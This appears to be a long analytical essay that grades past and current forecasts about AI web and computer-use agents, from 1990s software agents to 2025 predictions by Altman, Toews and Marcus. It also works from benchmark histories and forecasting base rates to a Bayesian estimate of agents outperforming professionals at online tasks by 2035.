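An executive can base a forecast on a product plan. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in the January blog post *Reflections* (2025) that agents might start work in companies within months. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reported that OpenAI would probably launch an agent that month, and Operator came out within three weeks. Companies also test models for months before releasing them, so Altman knew much more than outsiders about what OpenAI's agents could do. His prediction also depended on whether customers would trust the agents with real work, which he knew less about.

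Such forecasts also help the people who make them. A company can raise money and sign up customers more easily if investors and customers believe its product is about to transform work, and investors who already own shares in AI companies benefit from the same belief. Sceptics also have an audience to keep. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur known for his doubts about language models, had 50,000 newsletter subscribers when he published *Review of past predictions* at the start of 2025, and many presumably subscribed because of those doubts.

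Analysts sell research to companies that are planning their budgets. They survey clients about their buying plans, which are weak evidence of what the software will be able to do. They also estimate the size of future markets, typically by multiplying the number of possible customers by the share who will buy and the price they will pay. If each of those three estimates is double the true figure, the total is eight times too high.

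The research firm Forrester says in *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions* that an analyst whose predictions all come true has made either safe predictions or ones too vague to check, while one who gets everything wrong was probably seeking headlines.

### Software agents in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s an "agent" was any program that acted on a user's behalf, usually by following rules that a programmer had written. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, reported a forecast by Ovum, a British market research company, whose figures implied that sales of agent software in the US and Europe would grow from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000. Nwana thought this might be too optimistic, but he also warned that information businesses that ignored the technology might be committing commercial suicide. He worked at the research laboratories of BT, which was developing agents itself.

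Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Applying Agent Technology*, quoted a different forecast from a British market researcher, that worldwide sales would grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion by 2000. This implies growth of about 103% a year, compared with about 52% for the other forecast. Their starting points are even harder to reconcile, because sales in two regions in 1995 could hardly have been 13 times the world total of a year earlier.

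The figures probably differ because they cover different products. Nwana saw no chance that researchers would agree on a definition of "agent", and cited one author who counted software that redials a fax number as an agent. Hermans, in *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*, complained that vendors had begun to sell disk compressors as "compression agents". With definitions this loose, a market forecast could come true even if nobody owned an agent that could do their shopping. No one seems to have checked the totals forecast for 2000 against actual sales, and the forecasts are probably too vague to grade.

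Hermans, writing in about 1996, also collected predictions about what people would do with agents, which are easier to grade. Some came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, seeing a summary of one another's answers in between. One prediction was that by about 2000 a quarter of computer users would trust an agent to search the internet for products, and perhaps to buy them, except for large purchases such as cars. Another was that within ten years a quarter would let an agent anticipate what they wanted, choose a product and pay for it. Both were wrong. In 2006 people used websites to compare prices and read recommendations, but they still did nearly all the choosing and buying themselves. Software was also predicted to search as well as a research librarian in 1998, which arguably happened with the "deep research" agents of 2025.

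Some experts were sure that people would never let an agent buy anything for them. Others thought it would be 10 to 25 years before users could rely on agents to keep their personal information secure, which now looks like one of the better guesses.

A few years later, Nwana and Ndumu wrote in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* that Ovum had "wildly speculated". They used a trip from a town near London to the American East Coast to explain why personal travel agents had not appeared. The traveller's agent was supposed to negotiate with agents working for airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. It needed an up-to-date directory of those firms, which people still had to maintain by hand. All the agents needed a common language and had to use terms such as the "first leg" of a journey in the same sense. Airlines' old databases needed adapters before any agent could query them. Researchers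 had done well on planning, such as booking the flight before the taxi, but had largely neglected the tedious work of getting everyone's systems to communicate with one another.

Language models made much of that work unnecessary. A modern agent reads the airline's web page for human customers and usually works out what "first leg" means from the context, so the airline does not have to agree on a standard with anyone. The forecasters of the 1990s were right that people would want such a product, but they expected it to come from common standards. Hermans thought these could emerge in two or three years if they were good enough, as the web's page format had.

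Forecasts of shopping agents returned with smartphones. In 2014 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2016, digital assistants on phones would carry out more than $2 billion of online shopping on their own. This forecast is also hard to grade, because ordinary sales statistics do not count such purchases separately. Assistants such as Siri could look up a product in 2016 but seldom bought one unaided, so their purchases seem unlikely to have reached $2 billion.

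### Universe and Adept

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games and websites on which an AI could learn to use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, worked on an agent for operating web pages for the project. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said this work was so early that OpenAI should not have been doing it.

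The agents were supposed to learn by trial and error, earning a reward for completing a task. Suppose a web form takes ten correct actions in a row and the agent has 20 options each time. An agent that acts at random will complete the form about once in ten trillion attempts (20¹⁰), so it almost never earns a reward to learn from. A person knows what a "Submit" button is for before touching the form. Karpathy argues that an agent needs similar knowledge first, and agents now get it from a language model trained on vast amounts of text.

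Adept, a company founded in 2022, started from language models. It demonstrated a system called ACT-1 that carried out typed requests in a browser, such as finding a family house within a budget on a property site. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars but never released the general web agent it had promised, and in 2024 Amazon hired its founders and licensed its technology. In a prediction reproduced in *Web agents will go mainstream*, a question on a play-money market, the investor Rob Toews called Adept a cautionary tale but thought it had the right idea too early. He expected the idea to succeed in 2025.

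### Predictions for 2025

Toews predicted that in 2025 web agents would handle tasks such as paying a bill, managing a subscription, booking a doctor's appointment or ordering from Amazon well enough to become the next "killer app" for consumers. Traders on the play-money market at one point gave this a 55% chance, with Toews himself as the judge. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked it "Wrong". OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had all released agents that could use a browser, but none had become a mainstream product. He judged five of his ten predictions for the year correct.

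The technology writer John Battelle predicted that agents would not take off in 2025. In *Grading My 2025 Predictions*, Battelle (2025) counted this as correct and called consumer agents "a pipe dream". His evidence was thin, since he mostly asked readers who were happily using agents to contact him, but Toews reached the same conclusion against his own interest.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". A few useful agents in a few companies would arguably fulfil the first part, and he did not define a material change. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more specific prediction that ChatGPT would start doing things for people in the real world that year, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

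Newport concludes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this happened. He cites OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which spent 14 minutes on a property website trying and failing to select an option from a drop-down menu. Three years earlier, Adept had chosen a property site to demonstrate its own agent.

Toews notes that Anthropic launched the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched its own, Codex, that May. The two agents are the best evidence that Altman was partly right, although his prediction was wrong for other office work. Newport's verdict is too harsh in one respect, because he mistakenly treats both agents as achievements of earlier years that had raised false hopes for 2025.

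Marcus had predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but unreliable outside very narrow uses. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including this one. Most people would agree with him about agents. But his list was fairly safe by Forrester's standard. About half of the predictions were that something would "continue", and three of those, on unreliability, hallucinations and errors of reasoning, were much the same.

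Some statements were too vague to grade. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Financial Times (as quoted by Marcus) that AI would that year be able to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can do, but he listed no tasks. Marc Benioff of Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars but gave no firm deadline. Even people who knew the field well disagreed about whether 2025 had been "the year of agents". The software developer Willison (2025) accepted in October that it had. Karpathy had just rejected the phrase, and Willison realised that they defined "agents" differently. Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern.

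A yearly review by jessicata on the forum LessWrong offers a check on these grades. She reviews predictions she happens to come across (a convenience sample), preferring specific ones about the near future because she can grade them sooner. Of 11 predictions about 2025, she judged one correct (by Marcus), one partly correct and nine wrong or probably wrong. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. The ninth, her own prediction that models would still fail word puzzles like one she had set, underestimated it.

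She points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress, so her sample cannot show that forecasters in general were too optimistic. AI Digest's participants, who all answered the same questions, underestimated that year's OSWorld score by almost 13 points. Some of the wrong predictions in the review were only a little early. For example, one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI contributed to a proof of one of these problems in November 2026.

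Few of the 11 predictions concern agents. An enthusiast wrote that Manus, a general-purpose agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. This was plainly wrong. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. The review marks this false "in the relevant sense", because AI was probably writing less than 90% of the code that large technology companies put into their products. Commenters replied that Amodei may have meant 90% of all lines of code written anywhere, a share nobody has measured.

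The review also lists predictions for 2026, including one whose date has now passed. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, but only at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record in early May was about three hours.

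| Who | Prediction | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | The first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right for software, wrong for other work |
| Weil, OpenAI | ChatGPT does paperwork and books hotels for people | End of 2025 | Partly right: it existed but was unreliable |
| Toews, investor | Web agents become a mainstream consumer product | End of 2025 | Wrong |
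| Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Probably wrong |
| Enthusiast on Manus | An agent replaces half of white-collar jobs | Six months, in 2025 | Wrong |
| Battelle, writer | Agents do not take off | End of 2025 | Right for consumers |
| Marcus, sceptic | Agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Right, if coding counts as narrow |
| Schrittwieser, Anthropic | Models work autonomously for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Right at 50% success on software, not at 80% |

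### Ability, reliability or adoption

The forecasts of the 1990s failed because no program could plan and book a trip across other companies' systems. By 2025 agents could sometimes do such tasks, and the main problem was reliability. Toews blames his mistake mainly on this unreliability, saying that the products "demo well" but do not always work in everyday use.

An executive or investor who watches an agent succeed at a well-chosen task can easily overlook how often it would fail in regular use. Operator completed 61% of everyday web tasks in the Online-Mind2Web study, which is impressive in a demonstration. But someone who gave it five such tasks a week would get all five done correctly in only about one week in twelve (0.61⁵ is about 8%).

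Adoption is harder to separate from reliability, since people have good reason not to use an unreliable agent. In programming, adoption took weeks or months once agents improved. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that they were already disrupting how programmers normally worked. But programmers are unusually willing to try new tools, and they can test code before relying on it. An accounts department has no equally safe way to test an agent that pays invoices, so slow adoption may cause more of the forecasting errors once agents are reliable enough for office work.

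### Predictions that are still open

One prediction in the LessWrong review nearly matches the claim that agents will outperform humans online. Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI, wrote in 2025 that by 2026 AI would probably do any job "on the other side of a screen" better, faster and more cheaply than people. He will almost certainly be wrong, because with a few weeks left, the best agents still complete fewer than half of the tasks in tests based on real office work.

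The investor Tomasz Tunguz gave himself 7.85 out of 10 for his 2025 predictions. In *12 Predictions for 2026*, he expects businesses to pay more for agents than for people for the first time that year, at least for routine tasks. He bases this on passengers paying 31% more for Waymo's driverless taxis than for Uber. That is weak evidence about office work, where a customer may have to check what the agent has done.

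Anthropic expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Among other things, this AI would be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Agents that score 98% on office tasks in a browser are close to having this ability on familiar software. Taken literally, though, the prediction would be wrong if there were even one website the AI couldn't use.

Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a project, so outsiders may have to rely on Gartner's own surveys to check the prediction.

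Bill Gates wrote in November 2023 that within five years, or by November 2028, people would no longer need different apps for different tasks and would tell their device in everyday language what they wanted. Agents can already do part of this, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta now sell or give away consumer versions, but most people still open an app to buy a train ticket. Gates did not say how many people would have to switch, so whether his forecast is judged correct may depend on whether he meant that people would be able to use agents this way or that most people would do so.

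The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a prediction that will be much easier to judge, because he will know whether the task was done. He gives 2028 as his median date for AI that can do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The work is all online. The AI must collect receipts from various websites, notice what is missing, email people for their invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority.

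Marcus's longer forecast also remains open. In *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, Marcus (2025) agreed with enthusiasts that agents will eventually do a large share of knowledge work and be worth trillions of dollars. But he ruled this out from 2025 through 2027, and thought it unlikely before the end of the decade except in narrow uses. He argued that nobody can build a reliable agent without first solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Coding agents became useful before hallucination was fully solved, perhaps because tests catch many of their mistakes, so his argument is stronger for tasks without such checks.

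Two forecasts reach the mid-2030s. Ege Erdil, whose central estimate for the automation of remote work is about 2045, gives it roughly a 30% chance by 2035. He notes that extending the growth of AI companies' revenue would point to that earlier date. Karpathy, who predicts a "decade of agents", told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about ten years to build an agent that people would choose over an employee or intern. He said that agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers properly and could not remember what they had been told. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy answered that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, which "feels like a decade", and that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail.

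Two months later, Karpathy thought that coding agents had crossed a threshold, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026). His forecast covers far more than coding and runs until about 2035, so this does not refute it. One of the obstacles he named has shrunk considerably, since the best OSWorld score rose from about 70% in the month of the interview to 90% by the following August. Agents' trouble learning on the job may be harder to fix, and it makes them much less like employees if, for example, they have to be told every week which supplier the office prefers.

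## Base rates from earlier predictions and benchmarks

Agents have typically matched the human baseline on web benchmarks about two and a half years after the benchmarks' release. Usually, between a third and a half of technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead have come true on time. Every prediction of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 was wrong. Starting estimates based on these three records range from about 10% to over 90% for the chance that agents will outperform people at online tasks by 2035.

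### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is how often, or how fast, comparable things have happened before, and the set of comparable things is the reference class. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call reasoning from such a set the outside view. In one of their examples, the futurist Ray Kurzweil put AI in the same class as chips, hard drives and networks, which had all improved exponentially, and expected AI to do the same. Someone whose reference class was earlier predictions of thinking machines would have expected another disappointment.

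A useful reference class contains enough cases with similar causes to estimate a base rate, and it includes the failures. These conditions are hard to meet together. Web benchmarks are close to the subject, but only about ten have a usable human score. Researchers have graded hundreds of technology forecasts, but many are about rockets or farming.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of an unpredictable advance is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The history of benchmarks is a good guide to agents' progress at online work if more training will fix their remaining faults, but the history of predictions about human-level AI is more relevant if agents need a new idea, such as a way to learn on the job.

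### From a benchmark's release to the human score

MiniWoB++ is a collection of simple web pages on which an agent must, for example, click a button or complete a form. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) traces it to papers from 2017 and 2018. The agent in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) matched people's average score across 104 tasks, about four years after the 2018 version. People were much better than the agent at some tasks. But one task, which involved moving items, lowered people's average because they rarely succeeded at it, probably due to network delays.

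On WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real products, the date when agents overtake humans depends on the scoring. In *WebShop* (2022), eight paid workers bought exactly the right product 50% of the time and had an average partial score of 75.5. *A Training-free LLM Framework with Interaction between Contextually Related Subtasks* (2025) lists an agent from 2023 with a partial score of 75.9, so agents passed the workers on that measure after little more than a year. But the same agent got 38% of purchases completely right, and the best agent in the comparison got 48%. All the agents in the comparison used GPT-3.5, so a current model would very probably pass 50%. The workers' own success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%, although all of them had passed a qualifying test.

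People scored 78.2% on the browser tasks in *WebArena* (2023). *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reported a record 71.2% in January. In May, *cotomi Act* (2026) reported that its agent scored 80.4% on the 179 tasks that people had attempted, completing about four more than people did. The agent scored 76.5% without extra computation during the test.

Agents would have outperformed people on WebArena in October 2025 if they were allowed ten attempts at each task. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) completed 69.6% of the tasks on the first attempt and 84.9% within ten attempts. A user would still have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

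GAIA, released in November 2023, is a benchmark of questions that a general assistant might answer by browsing the web and reading files. Its human testers scored 92%. The official *GAIA Leaderboard* shows 93.4% for a system entered on 3 June 2026, and Steel.dev lists undated scores of 92.4%, so agents may have passed the human score somewhat earlier. The June system combined four models that all date from 2025 or earlier, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better software around the models.

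On some benchmarks, no agent is known to have matched the human score. One is *VisualWebArena* (2024), which requires agents to understand images on web pages. Seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks. When they failed, it was mostly because they made small mistakes, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list, or gave up after searching for five or ten minutes. An agent that checked its actions and kept searching could avoid both kinds of failure.

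*StoreBench* (2026) tests agents on running an online shop. People scored slightly higher on average than the best model (0.708 against 0.700) but reached the pass mark in 39% of scenarios, compared with the model's 49%. The comparison favours people because they could retry once.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | Agents reached it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 2018 | Average over 104 tasks | February 2022 | 4.0 |
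| WebShop | July 2022 | 75.5, partial score | 2023 | 1.3 |
| WebArena | July 2023 | 78.2% | May 2026 | 2.8 |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 92% | By June 2026 | 2.5 |
| VisualWebArena | January 2024 | 88.7% | Not known to have | More than 2.9 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 72.4% | December 2025 | 1.7 |
| WebGames | Early 2025 | 96% | Not known to have | More than 1.8 |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | At most 30% | At release | 0 |
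| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Near 100%, inferred | Not yet | More than 0.5 |
| StoreBench | October 2026 | 0.708, average score | Not yet | More than 0.1 |

The median for the six benchmarks that agents have passed is 2.1 years. This is too short, because it leaves out the benchmarks that are taking longest.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. For each age at which agents passed a benchmark, it takes the benchmarks known to have lasted at least that long and calculates the share that agents had still not passed. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the chance that a benchmark lasts beyond it. After the fourth pass, GAIA's at 2.5 years, the chance is 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 48%. This is the first time it falls below half, so the corrected median is 2.5 years.

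The figure is fairly stable. It stays at 2.5 years if VisualWebArena and WebGames are excluded, since agents may have passed their human scores without anyone publishing the result. It rises to 2.8 years if WebShop counts as unpassed under its strict score. Ten benchmarks is a very small sample, though, and several of the dates depend on margins of a few tasks.

If the chance of agents passing an unpassed benchmark stays the same every year, a median of 2.5 years gives a 92% chance that they will pass a given one within nine years (1 − 2^(−9/2.5)), or by the end of 2035. But passing a particular test is easier than doing online work in general, because developers can train their models on similar tasks. Researchers also keep replacing old tests with new ones. On *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), the best agents complete 62.3% of the tasks.

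*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, examines how soon a test stops distinguishing between the best models. It compares the highest and fifth-highest scores on 60 text benchmarks and counts a benchmark as highly saturated if the gap is less than about 0.6 of its standard error, using a deliberately cautious estimate of that error. On a test of 1,000 questions with top scores near 90%, a gap of under about 4.5 points would qualify.

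By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The difference between the age groups could easily be due to chance. The count of 29 also depends on how test size is adjusted for. Another method put more than 80% of the benchmarks in a different category, although their ranking hardly changed. The study did not use human scores, so it cannot confirm the 2.5-year median, because models can score about the same as one another while all are behind people or all are ahead. But it shows that many tests lose their value within two years, so any test on which people still lead in 2035 has probably not been written yet.

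### Technology forecasts made a decade or more ahead

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast was a hit if its average rating was at least as good as "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% were hits. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation.

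Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He finds a milder reading less plausible because the book separately lists 25 innovations as less likely.

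Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Although agents are software, 80% may be too high a base rate for forecasts about them. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is vague enough to be easily judged correct, while a forecast that agents will outperform professionals can fail on any of several conditions.

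Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter definition of a correct forecast. She graded forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2025 that agents would outperform people in 2035 would be correct if they did so between 2032 and 2038. If they did so in 2029, the forecast would be wrong, although a forecast of "by 2035" would be correct.

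Science fiction writers' predictions provide a less formal comparison. Arb Research searched the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, most of them for at least 30 years ahead. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker who asked for the study, says in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he chose these writers because their fame did not depend on correct predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that expertise made little difference to their accuracy.

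| Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | It had happened or was happening | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Judges agreed it had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Those about computers and communication | The same | About 80% |
| Mullins's ten-year forecasts (47) | It came within three years of the date | 34% |
| Mullins's technology forecasts (128) | It came within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
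| Asimov and Clarke | Graders judged the prediction correct | About 50% |
| Heinlein | The same | About 35% |

Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. This seems to favour extrapolation over surveys, though the evidence about experts comes almost entirely from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. Some of that study's forecasts were odd, such as one predicting a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, when the bazooka had existed since 1942.

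She also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But she could calculate an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. Many of the other 187 were presumably too optimistic, so leaving them out understates how optimistic the forecasts were, much as leaving out benchmarks that agents haven't passed makes agents' progress look faster.

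A hit rate is a poor measure of skill unless one knows how hard the forecasts were. In a separate review, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan achieved largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. In a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins estimated that random guesses would have been right 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy's own *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that comparison unconvincing. It also notes that most old forecasts came without probabilities, and that forecasters often had little reason to expect anyone to check them.

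### Predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who knew as much about the field as anyone alive, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. By 1985 computers could diagnose some diseases using rules written by experts, but they could not do most office jobs or manual trades such as plumbing.

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 such predictions, made from 1950 onwards. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. They classified 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been a similar distance away when they were made. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make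 the work seem important, but too distant to embarrass the forecaster during their career.

They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 22% of the predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, their spreadsheet had no column for experts. They used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model, so Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

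Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. Dates between 10 and 25 years away made up 54% of predictions by people working on AGI, 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. The clustering appears in most groups, and people working on AGI are among the most optimistic. That may be because optimists choose to work on AGI, so their optimism doesn't show that they know more.

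The data had other problems. Researchers preparing AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, entries collected in a biased way and summaries of whole surveys, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 predictions. People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. All six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

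In the cleaned data, people thought human-level AI was unlikely before a median year of 2033 and likely after a median year of 2037. A date in the mid-2030s was thus already typical of public predictions a decade ago, when it fitted the old pattern of placing human-level AI about twenty years away. The same date is now only nine years away, so forecasters who still give it no longer follow that pattern.

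Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Simon had neither advantage, but people who forecast agents' performance online have both to some extent, because new benchmark scores come out every few weeks and forecasters can consider searching, filling in forms and making purchases separately. Their forecasts may therefore be more accurate than past forecasts of human-level AI, which have a poor record.

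It also makes more sense to count decades as trials than to count the fifteen failures separately, since all fifteen happened because nobody had built human-level AI. Seven decades of AI research have not produced it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives 1/9, or 11%, for the next decade. For the nine years to the end of 2035, the figure is about 10%.

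### A worked estimate for 2035

Bayes' rule adjusts a base rate for current evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the forecast is false.

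One forecast is that by the end of 2035, agents will fully complete more online tasks than professionals do. The tasks must be realistic, take people several hours and be new to every developer, and the professionals may take as long as they normally would. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is a reasonable base rate for this forecast because Albright's judges assessed whether each innovation had arrived by a deadline. The starting odds are therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82.

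Agents have already passed people on several tests of shorter online tasks. Suppose the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 was 90% if the forecast is true and 30% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. But none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work in November met its standard for employees. Suppose the chance of that was 60% if the forecast is true and 90% if it is false, a ratio of two thirds. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2, so the odds rise to 1.64 and the probability to 62%.

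These four percentages are guesses, and readers can replace them with their own. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent given whether the forecast is true, which is doubtful because both depend on similar models. The table repeats the calculation for other reference classes. In the last column, the success on shorter tasks is nine times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, instead of three times, so the combined ratio is 6.

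| Reference class | Base rate | Combined ratio of 2 | Combined ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web benchmarks passed within nine years | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Kahn and Wiener on computers and communication | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| All of Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 45% | 62% | 83% |
| Human-level AI within nine years | 10% | 18% | 40% |

Changing the reference class moves the estimate by as much as 78 percentage points, while tripling the likelihood ratio moves it by at most 22. But the same ratio should not apply to every reference class. The base rate for benchmarks already includes agents' success on OSWorld and WebArena, so using that success as further evidence counts it twice. Without the double counting, the estimate is 88%. The base rate for human-level AI reflects only seven decades without success and leaves out the progress of language models, so a larger ratio is easier to defend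 there, and 40% is more sensible than 18%.

Even 40% is probably too low for online work, because human-level AI also has to do physical jobs. The 88% is probably too high, because many of the benchmarks were public for years before agents passed them, whereas no developer will have seen the tasks in advance.
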